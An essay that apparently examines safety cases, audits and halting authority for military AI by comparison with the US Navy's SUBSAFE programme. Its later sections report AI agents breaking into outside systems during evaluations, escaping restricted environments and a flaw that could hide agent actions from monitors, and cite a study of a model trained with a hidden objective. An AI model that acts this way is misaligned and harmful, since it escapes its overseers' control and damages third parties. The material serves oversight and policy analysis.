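AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute have started to write safety cases for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic mention safety cases in their safety policies. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think much of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method.

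Feakins and colleagues mainly object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. The developer tests the model, finds no dangerous behaviour and argues that it is safe to deploy. But an aircraft engine, they argue, is safe because its engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, not because it passed its tests. A safety case should begin with the first design decisions and continue until the system goes out of use. It should record which hazards the engineers removed, which they only reduced, and who accepted the remaining risk.

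One document cites evidence for a claim about cyberattacks but gives no argument connecting the two. A document like that can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

The criticism is right about the timing. It took the panel little effort to find that the trawler was one pixel long, because nobody had trained the final network yet. If a headquarters sees a safety case only after buying a planning model, it can't ask the developer to choose different training data.

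A record of careful decisions is better evidence of safety for an aircraft engine than for a language model. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases depend on a precise specification and known failure modes, whereas developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training. Good training decisions are therefore weaker evidence that the finished model is safe, and the safety case has to rely more on the final tests. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* illustrates the difficulty, because it shows clearly where evidence about deceptive models should go but uses placeholders such as "X%" for many of the results.

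Lee and colleagues describe another problem that would affect the planning model. When nobody knows the right answer, developers often argue that a system is no worse than what people use now. A headquarters could compare the model's supply plans with those of its staff, who were never certified.

### How safe is safe enough?

A safety case can show that a system meets a risk threshold, but someone has to set the threshold first. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have started setting these thresholds themselves and have no right to. They rely on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought experts should measure a risk and democratic institutions should decide how much of it the public will accept. On this view, military AI must meet thresholds society has already established for dangerous systems, and armed forces should not use it where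 it can't.

Safety integrity levels are one example of such thresholds. Engineers use them for equipment such as emergency shutdown systems, and each level limits how often a safety function may fail when needed. The last column applies the 3/*n* rule to trials with no failures.

| Level | Permitted chance of failure when needed | Clean trials needed to show the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 10 per cent | 30 |
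| 2 | 0.1 to 1 per cent | 300 |
| 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 per cent | 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 per cent | 30,000 |

A vessel classifier could meet the numerical targets for the first two levels in peacetime. The standard also has rules for how engineers develop the software, many of which would be hard for a learned system to meet.

This position usefully prevents a supplier from changing the threshold after seeing the results. It is hard to apply, though, because armed forces don't have one established threshold. SUBSAFE has no numerical threshold, and its requirements came mainly from admirals and engineers after an accident, not from a public debate about acceptable losses.

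Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a threshold, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The objection is serious, especially when many boats carry copies of one network. But suppose a lookout is wrong 8 times in 100, the network is wrong 3 times in 100, and the threshold is 1 in 100. The navy still has to identify ships, and rejecting the network would leave it with the lookout. A sensible rule might apply the threshold to the whole system, including the lookout, and use the comparison with human performance only to choose between ways of trying to meet it.

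Bloomfield and Rushby accept demanding thresholds but try to apply them to the conventional guards around the network instead of the network itself. Where no guard can check the network's label, as when the label determines whether someone fires, their position is close to that of Khlaaf and Myers West.

Touzet and colleagues want to combine the two kinds of reasoning that nuclear regulators use. For the worst outcomes, they would require a design that withstands a fixed set of failures, like a reactor's design basis accidents. They would estimate the probabilities of the rest. On the unmanned boat, engineers could show that no wrong label can release a weapon, because a person must confirm the target from a second source. They could then estimate how often wrong labels will waste an operator's time.

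This division seems the most practical of the three for a system with a narrow job, and it would let a review panel spend its time on the few failures that kill people. The engineers must be able to identify the worst outcomes and block them. For a planning model that can write any order, they may not know enough to do either. The headquarters would then have to narrow the model's job or reject the model, as Khlaaf and Myers West recommend.

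## Independent audit

A warrant holder ruling on a thin valve relies on a record of its thickness, and a panel reviewing a safety case relies on a file of test results. The people who wrote these documents may have been careless or dishonest, so the Navy has sent out auditors since the first year of SUBSAFE.

### One boat or one organisation

In a certification audit, auditors check a planned sample of the SUBSAFE work on one boat at the end of its construction or a major overhaul. According to Sullivan, they read the objective quality evidence and inspect some of the installed equipment before the boat goes on sea trials. A functional audit covers an organisation, such as a shipyard, an engineering office or NAVSEA headquarters itself. The auditors review its policies and procedures and watch some of the work in progress to judge whether it can produce parts and designs that the Navy could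 certify.

The Navy needs both because of what a sample can and can't detect. Suppose a boat's file holds 1,000 records and auditors read 60 of them, picked at random. If 5 per cent of the records are bad, the chance that they see at least one is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

If only one record in the file is bad, the chance that the sample includes it is 6 per cent. Auditors who sample will therefore usually catch a careless organisation but miss a single mistake by a careful one. *NNSY Auditors Answer the Call to Support the Corporate Special Emphasis Programs* (Norfolk Naval Shipyard, 2022) calls functional audits the basis for successful certification audits.

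### From the crew to headquarters

Someone does check every job, but only at the lowest level. For attack submarines in the Atlantic, the DoD Inspector General describes four layers:

| Who checks | What they check | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The boat's own quality assurance staff | SUBSAFE maintenance aboard | Every job |
| The squadron | The boat's quality assurance programme | When the training plan or the submarine force calls for it |
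| Submarine Force Atlantic | The squadron's programme | Every year, with gaps of no more than 18 months |
| NAVSEA's SUBSAFE office | The attack submarine programme office | Every year |

If the squadron finds a deficiency that affects the boat's certification, the crew must correct it and the squadron must verify the correction before the boat next goes to sea.

Shipyards have their own audit cycle. Norfolk audits itself in odd years, and NAVSEA audits it in even years. Private firms that repair submarines get a functional audit every two years, and Schaffer says a firm stays on the Navy's list of authorised firms only if the results are satisfactory. Each organisation also audits itself shortly before NAVSEA arrives. It can then compare its list of problems with NAVSEA's to see how well it knows its own faults.

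The auditors mostly do SUBSAFE work themselves. To join a NAVSEA certification audit even as a trainee, a person needs three years in the programme, a training course and two internal audits. The trainee qualifies after two NAVSEA audits with good evaluations. These auditors know where mistakes are easily missed, but they also belong to the community they are auditing, and a colleague they criticise one year may audit their own yard the next.

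### What the Inspector General found in 2026

The Inspector General is part of the Pentagon but outside the Navy. In April 2026 the office published its evaluation of SUBSAFE maintenance on three Virginia-class submarines, USS New Hampshire, USS John Warner and USS Oregon.

The most informative case is the submarine New Hampshire, whose squadron rated the boat's SUBSAFE programme below standards in June 2023 and reported six deficiencies, two needing immediate correction. The crew looked for the root causes, dealt with all six and reported back within the deadlines of 15 and 60 days. At headquarters level, NAVSEA's auditors made 15 recommendations to the attack submarine programme office in 2024 and 2025, and the office had closed all but the one about serialised records. The Inspector General concluded that the oversight was effective and made no new recommendations.

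This rests on rather little evidence. The three boats were the ones available in port, and none belonged to the Pacific fleet. The evaluators read four work packages from only two of the boats, because Oregon went to sea before they could get its papers. Even if the four packages were a random sample and all faultless, as many as 53 per cent of the rest could be faulty, since four packages drawn at that fault rate would all be faultless about 5 per cent of the time ((1 − 0.53)⁴ ≈ 0.05).

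The evaluators also worked mainly from other auditors' reports. They could see that Navy auditors find faults and follow them up, but not how many faults the auditors miss. Submarine Force Atlantic audited the two squadrons six times between 2023 and 2025 and rated every category satisfactory each time. Nobody can tell from the ratings whether the squadrons are very good or the auditors are lenient.

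### How audit decays

In the 1980s the Navy discovered that its SUBSAFE programme had slipped despite two decades of audits. NAVSEA ordered a thorough evaluation of the programme in 1984, and the following year it set up the safety and quality assurance office as an independent organisation within its submarine directorate. The office's auditors found discrepancies inside the certification boundary, and several incidents involving SUBSAFE components raised doubts about the quality of the work. The Navy's chief engineer then appointed a senior group to review the programme at submarine facilities. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 made the review more urgent.

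These reviews found that people had become complacent and were treating standards as goals. Sullivan says past success had led to the complacency, and that people had also grown lax about aspects of the boats' configuration.

Auditors helped to uncover the problem, which is some evidence that audit works, but the ordinary audits the Navy had run since 1963 had not stopped the decline. It took a newly independent office and a special review to expose it. One lesson the Navy drew was that safety and quality organisations need enough authority and freedom from outside pressure. In 2015 Schaffer still listed complacency, shrinking budgets and short memories among the threats to the programme.

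An armed force that audits neural networks could measure this kind of decay. Once a year it could give its auditors a file with 20 planted errors, such as a test result copied from the wrong version, and count how many they find. If they find 18 one year and 11 the next, the audits are getting worse. A faulty network is harmless as long as nobody installs it on a boat, whereas no shipyard would fit a cracked valve to a submarine to test its inspectors.

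### What an auditor of a network could check

Much of the naval auditors' routine would work for the vessel classifier. An auditor could choose five boats, copy the weights from their computers and check that the hashes match those of the certified version. She could also watch the team run its tests, because a written procedure doesn't show whether the team leaves out difficult photographs without reporting it.

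She could then go beyond repeating the developers' test and use photographs that they have never seen. Suppose the developers report 97 per cent on 10,000 photographs, she gets 93 per cent on 1,000, and every photograph comes from a separate encounter. The usual size of a chance difference between the two scores is

√(0.97 × 0.03 / 10,000 + 0.93 × 0.07 / 1,000) ≈ 0.8 points.

The 4-point difference is about five times that, so it is unlikely to be luck. Her photographs may be harder, or the developers may have fitted the network too closely to their own photographs. She would have to find out which before accusing anyone.

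Reruns are less exact for the planning model because its software usually picks each fragment of text partly at random. If the staff recorded 60 successes on 100 supply problems and the auditor gets 52, chance could easily explain the difference. She would need several hundred problems to distinguish an eight-point exaggeration from chance.

Incident reports are harder to check, because the auditor has to look for incidents that nobody reported. Comparing two independent sources helps. Schaffer describes how the Navy caught Bristol Alloys, a distributor that had been altering its material records. Someone asked both the distributor and the original mill for the same record, and the copies didn't match. Investigators then found widespread falsification, and the owner went to jail.

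An auditor could do something similar with the unmanned boat. Suppose its log lists 40 mislabelled vessels. The auditor has reviewers check a random part of the stored video, and they find 20, ten of which are in the log. The log therefore seems to contain about half of the errors, so the true total is about 80. If the reviewers miss the same difficult cases that the operators missed, the total is higher still.

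### When following the procedure proves little

All these checks can show whether the developers did what they said they did. A navy can use the results to predict the network's behaviour only to the extent that good procedure correlates with good behaviour.

Schaffer describes how revisions to a commercial pipe standard made some tests optional, although the Navy's own specification still required them. Distributors stopped doing the tests, the Navy's receiving inspectors also misread the change, and untested pipe went into critical places on submarines. The Navy then had to decide for each installation whether the pipe was acceptable, which engineers can do because they know which property of the metal each test measures. An auditor who finds that the classifier's developers skipped their second round of labelling can report the omission, but she can't calculate how many more vessels the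 classifier will mislabel because of it.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all pipes are sound, and an audit of their records passes 95 per cent of the sound pipes and 5 per cent of the unsound ones. A pipe that passes then has a 95/(95 + 5), or 95 per cent, chance of being sound. Suppose half of all networks are also good enough for their job, but the audit passes 90 per cent of the good networks and 80 per cent of the bad ones, because careful developers often produce bad networks. A network that passes then has a 90/(90 + 80), or about 53 per cent, chance of being good, only slightly higher than the 50 per cent chance before the audit.

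The Pentagon has not filled this gap with a detailed standard. The test office's manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, DoD Manual 5000.101, dates from December 2024. Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, several of whom worked in the Pentagon's AI office, made a broader, non-binding proposal in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025). Developers would write an assurance plan, build a case that the system will do its job without unacceptable risk, and reassess it after major changes. But the framework sets no required level of performance, prescribes no test methods and does not specify who should assess what. Developers set the criteria themselves, with guidance from their own organisation. An auditor would therefore have to pass two programmes that both followed the framework, even if one accepted ten times as many errors as the other.

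Audit arguably transfers to AI almost intact, because comparing signatures, versions and logs does not depend on the properties of steel. The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, is much more pessimistic. It shares their objection to risk thresholds that developers set for themselves, and adds that company secrecy and military classification keep outsiders from checking. The institute thinks the lack of evidence supports a moratorium on military uses of AI until someone can provide sufficient assurance.

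The institute is right about the thresholds, but audits are still useful. An auditor who exposes a false test score helps even if no standard exists, because nobody can judge a network from false numbers. An audit gives false comfort when a commander reads "passed its audit" as "safe". An audit report could make that mistake less likely by including the error rate the auditor measured, the conditions in which she measured it and the steps the developers skipped.

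Audits could also help create the missing standard. If auditors recorded how developers built 200 networks and how often each one later failed in service, researchers could learn which practices are associated with fewer failures. At present, a navy that requires a second round of labelling is making a reasonable guess that it will reduce failures.

### What the auditor needs

An auditor needs access to the model itself. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send requests to the model and did not discover it. One team's failure is weak evidence, but a headquarters that rents a planning model from a supplier would have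 the same limited access.

The auditor also needs expertise, funding that the audited programme can't take away, and enough rank to disagree with a programme manager. An overseer can lose these quickly, as recent events at the Pentagon's operational test office show. Congress created the office in 1983 to oversee realistic testing of weapons, and its director reports to the secretary of defense and to Congress. The office is the Pentagon's main independent check on whether new weapons work, though it does not do SUBSAFE-style audits.

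In May 2025, Secretary Hegseth's memorandum *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025) cut the office to 30 civilian posts. Counts of the earlier staff differ. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, while Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by Congress's audit agency, the GAO, includes a breakdown by department whose figures for May 2025 add up to 89. The same breakdown shows a partial recovery to 45 authorised posts by January 2026.

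The office also cut the list of programmes it oversees from 265 to 173. Based on the count of 126 posts, it had about two programmes per civilian post before the cuts and nearly six just afterwards. With 45 posts and 173 programmes, it would have about four.

Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. When work on a support contract stopped, they lost access to test data for about two months because the contractor kept the data. The office also lost its senior civilian deputy directors. In a letter released in August by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), two Democratic members of Congress cited GAO's finding that those posts had put the office "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapon programmes.

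Hegseth said he made the cuts because the office performed redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes, and former officials told Defense One that safety might not suffer. GAO did not identify a weapon that failed because of the cuts, but that is not very reassuring, because a weaker test office is less likely to notice such a weapon.

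Outsiders also have less information now. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed the annual reports on its findings from its public website, and readers now need a Defense Department access card. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) relays an official's explanation that foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The concern is plausible, since a list of conditions in which a classifier fails would be useful to an enemy. A separate unclassified version can leave out such details and still show the public whether a system passed, and the members of Congress say the law requires one.

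An auditor also needs someone who will act on the findings. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations about the Pentagon's weapon testing policies, and the department fully agreed with seven. By August 2026 it had addressed none of them, according to the letter. NAVSEA's programme office closed 14 of its 15. The comparison is a little unfair, because the programme office had more time for some of its corrections and rewriting policy for a whole department is slow. But GAO can only recommend changes, while NAVSEA's auditors can demand a report on each correction or a plan with a completion date.

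### A new duty to assess military AI

Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to create a team to assess its AI models. It also requires a department-wide framework with standards for performance (Congressional Research Service, 2026). AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives the deadlines as June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for the framework. According to the summary in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and the team ends by 2030.

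The framework could supply part of the standard that auditors lack. Its weakness is that the head of the Pentagon's AI office leads the team, and that office also has to meet Hegseth's 30-day target for new models. This is like putting the programme manager in charge of a SUBSAFE audit. The act doesn't prevent the department from giving the actual assessments to people outside the AI office, and doing so would be wise.

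The Navy audits a submarine's maintenance for as long as the boat is in use, but a team that ends by 2030 can't follow an AI system through its years of service.

The next authorisation act may add to this. The House Armed Services Committee's proposals for fiscal year 2027 included an AI incident reporting programme and a framework for rapid deployment of AI models. Incident reports from across the department would be very useful to auditors, who could compare them with each programme's own log. The House passed its bill in July by 216 votes to 212, according to POGO (2026), a group that campaigns for government oversight. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reports that Congress had still not agreed on a final text in mid-November.

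### Auditors inside the suppliers

An armed force that buys a language model depends on how the supplier trained and tested it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

A naval supervising authority has long monitored each contractor at the Navy's shipyards. Its staff work for the Navy, which is the customer, and the contractor needs the Navy's certification before the boat can go to sea. An AI company that invites evaluators in can presumably ask them to leave, unless a contract says otherwise. But evaluators inside the company could see things that no customer can, such as training data and failed tests.

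On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord at the White House. AP reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. A submarine repair firm that does badly in its audit can lose its place on the Navy's list and the work that comes with it, but the accord has no comparable penalty.

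An armed force could impose the penalty through its contracts, by buying planning models only from companies that let an outside auditor see the weights, training records and incident reports and send the findings directly to the customer. The force would still have to test the model on its own supply problems, because an auditor looking for dangerous abilities in a general-purpose model has no particular reason to check whether it reads bridge limits correctly.

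## Authority to halt operations

Finding a bad weld achieves little unless someone has the power to keep the submarine in port. The US Navy can refuse to certify a submarine, restrict how crews use it, or withdraw every vessel or aircraft of one type until engineers understand a fault. An armed force that relies on learned systems would need all three powers, and withdrawal would be the hardest to use.

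### Refusing, restricting and withdrawing

Certification can be refused at a meeting where the programme manager presents the submarine's records to the certifying official, with the technical authority and the SUBSAFE office present. Sullivan told Congress that each participant can stop the process until the issue is resolved. A programme manager who is months behind schedule therefore can't outvote an engineer who doubts a valve. The official must also confirm that everyone agrees and discuss any dissent.

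The depth limit that the Navy imposed on all its submarines after losing Thresher is an example of restricted use. It reduced the pressure on every joint before anyone knew which part had failed, and the boats could keep operating.

According to the DoD Inspector General, a crew must fix any deficiency affecting certification before the boat next gets under way. To enforce this rule before a submerged voyage, the boat's quality assurance officer goes through a checklist with his counterpart from the squadron to confirm that no such deficiency is still open. The evaluators found no SUBSAFE problem that had prevented a submarine from starting its mission, so the evaluation has no example of an officer holding a boat in port when an admiral wanted it at sea.

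A recent naval example of withdrawing a whole type is the grounding of the V-22 Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. One crashed off Japan in November 2023, killing all eight people aboard, and a week later the US military grounded every Osprey it had. Naval Air Systems Command let them fly again in March 2024, at first only within 30 minutes of an airfield where they could land. During the grounding, the Navy used the C-2 Greyhound, an older aircraft that the Osprey was replacing, to supply its aircraft carriers. If the Navy had already retired the Greyhound, grounding the Osprey would have been a much harder decision.

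### What a halt needs

A halt works best when a named person or office has the power to order it, because otherwise people who see a problem may wait for someone else to act. The conditions that trigger it should be written down beforehand. A squadron officer doesn't have to argue about whether an open deficiency is serious enough to delay a voyage, because the written rule already requires the delay.

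The system also needs a safe state, such as a submarine at its pier or an aircraft on the ground, and a known procedure for returning to service. Without that procedure, people will hesitate to order a halt because they can't say when it will end. They may also lift it under pressure without having fixed anything.

Finally, the person with the authority to halt operations should not be responsible for the schedule. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, describes what happened when the Osprey programme came under schedule pressure. It had planned 103 tests of a hazard called vortex ring state, in which a rotor descends into its own downwash and loses lift, but carried out only 33. In April 2000 vortex ring state caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing all the testing they could.

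Nobody can know whether the other 70 tests would have prevented the crash. The flight manual limited how fast the aircraft could descend at low forward speed, and investigators found that the aircraft had exceeded that limit. But the programme had learned less than planned about the conditions in which vortex ring state begins, which later tests mapped. Another crash, with a different cause, killed four Marines that December, and the Ospreys did not fly again until May 2002.

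### One flaw in fifty boats

Software seems much easier to halt than an aircraft. A navy could switch off the vessel classifier on 50 unmanned boats by radio within minutes, and Directive 3000.09 already requires clear procedures for switching an autonomous weapon's functions on and off. The difficulty comes afterwards, because every boat carries the same neural network and a common-cause failure can make the navy stop using all the copies at once.

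Suppose a reviewer discovers that the classifier labels patrol craft with nets over the stern as trawlers. The boats still keep a safe distance from every vessel, whatever its label. But without the classifier, a person has to look at every picture. Each boat meets a vessel every ten minutes, so together the boats meet 7,200 a day. At one minute per picture, checking them all takes five people on watch around the clock, rather than the one the navy has.

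| Choice | People on watch | What the navy gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Switch the classifier off and keep all 50 boats working | 5 | Four more people on every watch |
| Switch it off without adding people | 1 | The patrols of 40 boats |
| Leave it on, but have a person check every vessel labelled "trawler" | 2 | One more person on every watch |
| Carry on as before | 1 | Warning of any patrol craft disguised with nets |

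Checking the pictures labelled "trawler" is the best choice here. If one picture in five has that label, this adds 1,440 pictures a day, or one a minute, which a second person could just about handle. This works only because the navy knows which label to distrust. If the flaw could produce any of the 40 labels, the navy would again need five people.

These figures also hold only if the people on watch can still tell a patrol craft from a trawler after a year of leaving the job to the network. The navy could preserve that skill by having them label a few hundred pictures a month without seeing the network's answers. The periodic inspections could use these labels, since they need fresh ones anyway.

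### Choosing the trigger

Under the inspection rule suggested earlier, which allows at most 17 errors in 300 encounters, a reliable classifier would fail by bad luck about once in 200 inspections. With 50 boats each inspected four times a year, the navy should expect about one false alarm a year, even though the rate seems safe enough for one boat. If each false alarm stopped the whole fleet, officers would soon look for reasons to ignore the rule.

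A better rule would restrict a single boat after one failed inspection and halt the fleet only after two in the same quarter. With a sound classifier, two failures would fall in the same quarter by chance only about once in ten years. If a real change raised the error rate to 8 per cent across the fleet, about 45 of the 50 boats would fail at once, so the two-failure rule would hardly ever miss it.

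Counting errors won't reveal a rare disguise, because three missed patrol craft carrying nets would go unnoticed among thousands of ordinary vessels. The navy therefore needs another trigger for patterns in the errors, such as three missed warships with the same kind of disguise.

Reinstalling the last certified version is the right way to return the system to service if an update caused the problem. But the older version learned from most of the same photographs and may make the same mistake, so engineers should test it on the disguised craft before reinstalling it.

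### Stopping in the middle of a fight

A submarine with a bad valve can usually go home. In combat, switching off the classifier may be more dangerous than leaving it on.

Suppose the boats are watching for enemy patrol craft, each of which passes one boat. The classifier normally detects 95 in 100, but it misses all those with nets. The navy has only one person on watch. If it switches the classifier off, that person can cover ten of the 50 boats and detects 95 per cent of the craft that pass them, which is 19 per cent of the total. If the navy leaves the classifier on and the enemy has disguised a fraction *f* of its craft, the boats detect 95 × (1 − *f*) per cent. Switching it off is better only if

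95 × (1 − *f*) < 19, or *f* > 0.8.

The navy would gain by switching off a classifier it knows to be faulty only if the enemy disguised more than four-fifths of its craft.

An enemy who learned the halting rule could also exploit it. If three disguised craft are enough to make the navy switch off 50 boats, an enemy could blind it with three cans of paint or a few old nets. The wartime rule should therefore start with a restriction rather than a full halt, and the navy should keep the exact trigger secret.

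The case for halting is stronger if somebody may fire because of a label, since a classifier that mistakes a trawler for a warship could then get the trawler's crew killed. The navy can also stop using the labels for targeting without losing its lookout. It would therefore make sense to let an engineer outside the operation's chain of command forbid the use of labels in decisions to fire, and to let the commander decide whether the boats keep watching. The commander knows how losing the lookout would affect the operation, which the engineer may not.

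A headquarters that halts its planning model has to plan by hand. A convoy may leave a day late if officers have practised this every month, but if nobody has done it for two years, they may not know where to find the bridge surveys. The headquarters can test how well its officers would cope by switching the model off for a day in peacetime, without warning.

### The drone-boat accidents of 2025

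The US Navy has already had accidents with unmanned boats. Reuters reported in August 2025 that one had stalled during a test off California the previous month, and that another had run into its side, gone over the deck and fallen back into the water. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the two boats. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water.

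Reuters' sources blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Conventional software can fail in all these ways, and the account does not attribute either accident to a learned component, so it would be wrong to cite them as failures of a neural network.

After the California test, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the suppliers of the autonomy software. A buyer can therefore stop a supplier's work, but the supplier does not learn from an indefinite pause what it has to fix. An armed force that writes such contracts could state in advance which test results would end a pause.

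### OpenAI's pauses

Two AI companies halted parts of their own work in 2026. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately paused research in which its most advanced models could run code or use tools with access to the internet.

OpenAI then began a wider pause, which it announced on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards good results, on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It cited the break-in and early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August under new security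 requirements but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September.

OpenAI itself decided to pause some frontier AI training. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked the pause to the company's commitment to intervene when a model's abilities outpace safety work. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that the company had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay Astra's release.

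In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some escaped and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

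That is a better route back than waiting two weeks, because people tried to make the new safeguards fail. It still lacked a step the Navy requires, which is for the submarine squadron to verify the crew's correction before the boat sails. A review earlier in the year by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says OpenAI told the two groups it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed.

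OpenAI also adopted a standing rule that resembles the Navy's. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Anyone who wants to continue has to show that continuing is safe, as in a SUBSAFE certification meeting.

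The company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so an agent might keep working for an hour before anyone stops it. That delay could be acceptable for a training run, but two boats closing at 20 metres per second together cover 72 kilometres in an hour. The unmanned boat still needs an automatic fallback that acts in seconds.

### Anthropic's pauses and its earlier pledge

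On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own pause.

NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports, from the company's filing for its stock market listing, that a mistake had left a cybersecurity test connected to the internet and that four models got into real computer systems in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments. Most of the training had resumed by 31 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, but some environments were still waiting for human review. Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the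 brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks* notes that the company gave no date for restarting the external evaluations.

In a later assessment, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The incidents themselves led to the halt, much as the loss of Thresher led to the depth limit. A written trigger would not have helped if it depended on those audits.

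Amodei announced Anthropic's most recent delay on 30 November, moving the start of the first stage of training for its next model from November to January. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that no incident had prompted the decision and that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. Amodei said he could extend the delay if the progress by January did not satisfy him (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The stock market filing, which came earlier, also mentions a delay of more than a month to protect a new model from theft, but it is unclear whether this was part of the same postponement.

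By then, Anthropic had weakened its written commitment to pause. It had pledged to stop training powerful models if their abilities exceeded its ability to control them, but removed that pledge from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe.

The later pauses show that a company can stop without having promised to. They don't show that the pledge was worthless, because a promise matters most when stopping is expensive and the company would rather continue. Anthropic warned investors in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. The old pledge was weak because the company could always rewrite it, whereas a Navy programme manager can't rewrite a SUBSAFE requirement that has become inconvenient.

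Amodei now wants legislation that would let regulators block the training, internal use or release of a model if they judge the risk unacceptable. This would give the power to halt work to someone who doesn't sell the model. It would also partly answer Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, since a regulator could stop the company's American competitors too.

### Competition and trust

Armed forces face a similar problem, but no regulator can make their enemies stop. Scharre argues that competition may lead them to field AI before testing it properly, because they fear that a rival will have it first. He rejects the phrase "arms race", partly because military spending on AI was too small when he wrote, but he thinks the pressure to compromise safety is real.

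Scharre points out that armed forces already accept many accidents. Between 2006 and 2020, accidents outside war killed more than 5,000 US service members and accounted for nearly 32 per cent of all deaths in the services. Commanders regard some training deaths as part of preparing for war. With a new technology, they don't know how much risk they are accepting, because nobody has an accident rate for it yet. Hegseth's instruction to treat slow adoption of AI as a greater risk than imperfect alignment fits Scharre's argument well, though it doesn't prove that anyone has skipped a test as a result.

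The main reply is that commanders want weapons they can trust. A missile that turns back towards its own ship gives no advantage over an enemy, and military equipment often has to survive harsher conditions than civilian equipment. Scharre accepts that armed forces have strong reasons to want reliable systems, but he disputes the idea that their slow bureaucracy will protect them. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to go from conception to operational use, yet it went into production before its first test flight.

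Commanders want reliable systems, but that doesn't settle who decides whether to accept them. The Marines aboard the Osprey in April 2000 presumably wanted a fully tested aircraft, but they had no say in the 70 missing tests. A commander's wish for a reliable classifier will have little effect if the programme manager controls the testing budget and nobody else can refuse to accept the system.

US stock exchanges all halt trading for 15 minutes if the main share index falls by 7 per cent in a day. Traders don't lose business to a rival by stopping, because the rival has to stop too. Scharre notes that states have no authority above them to impose such a halt, so any joint restraint has to come from the states themselves. He suggests that they start by being more open about how they test.

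An armed force can still keep strict rules without an agreement. Scharre names the US submarine community as an exception to the military tolerance of accidents and credits strict procedures such as SUBSAFE. The Navy followed those procedures, and kept the power to hold a boat in port, through more than 25 years of competition with the Soviet Union, whose submarine force had a much higher accident rate. But the Navy had adopted that power after losing 129 people, and an armed force that has not yet had a comparable disaster with AI may find the delays harder to accept.
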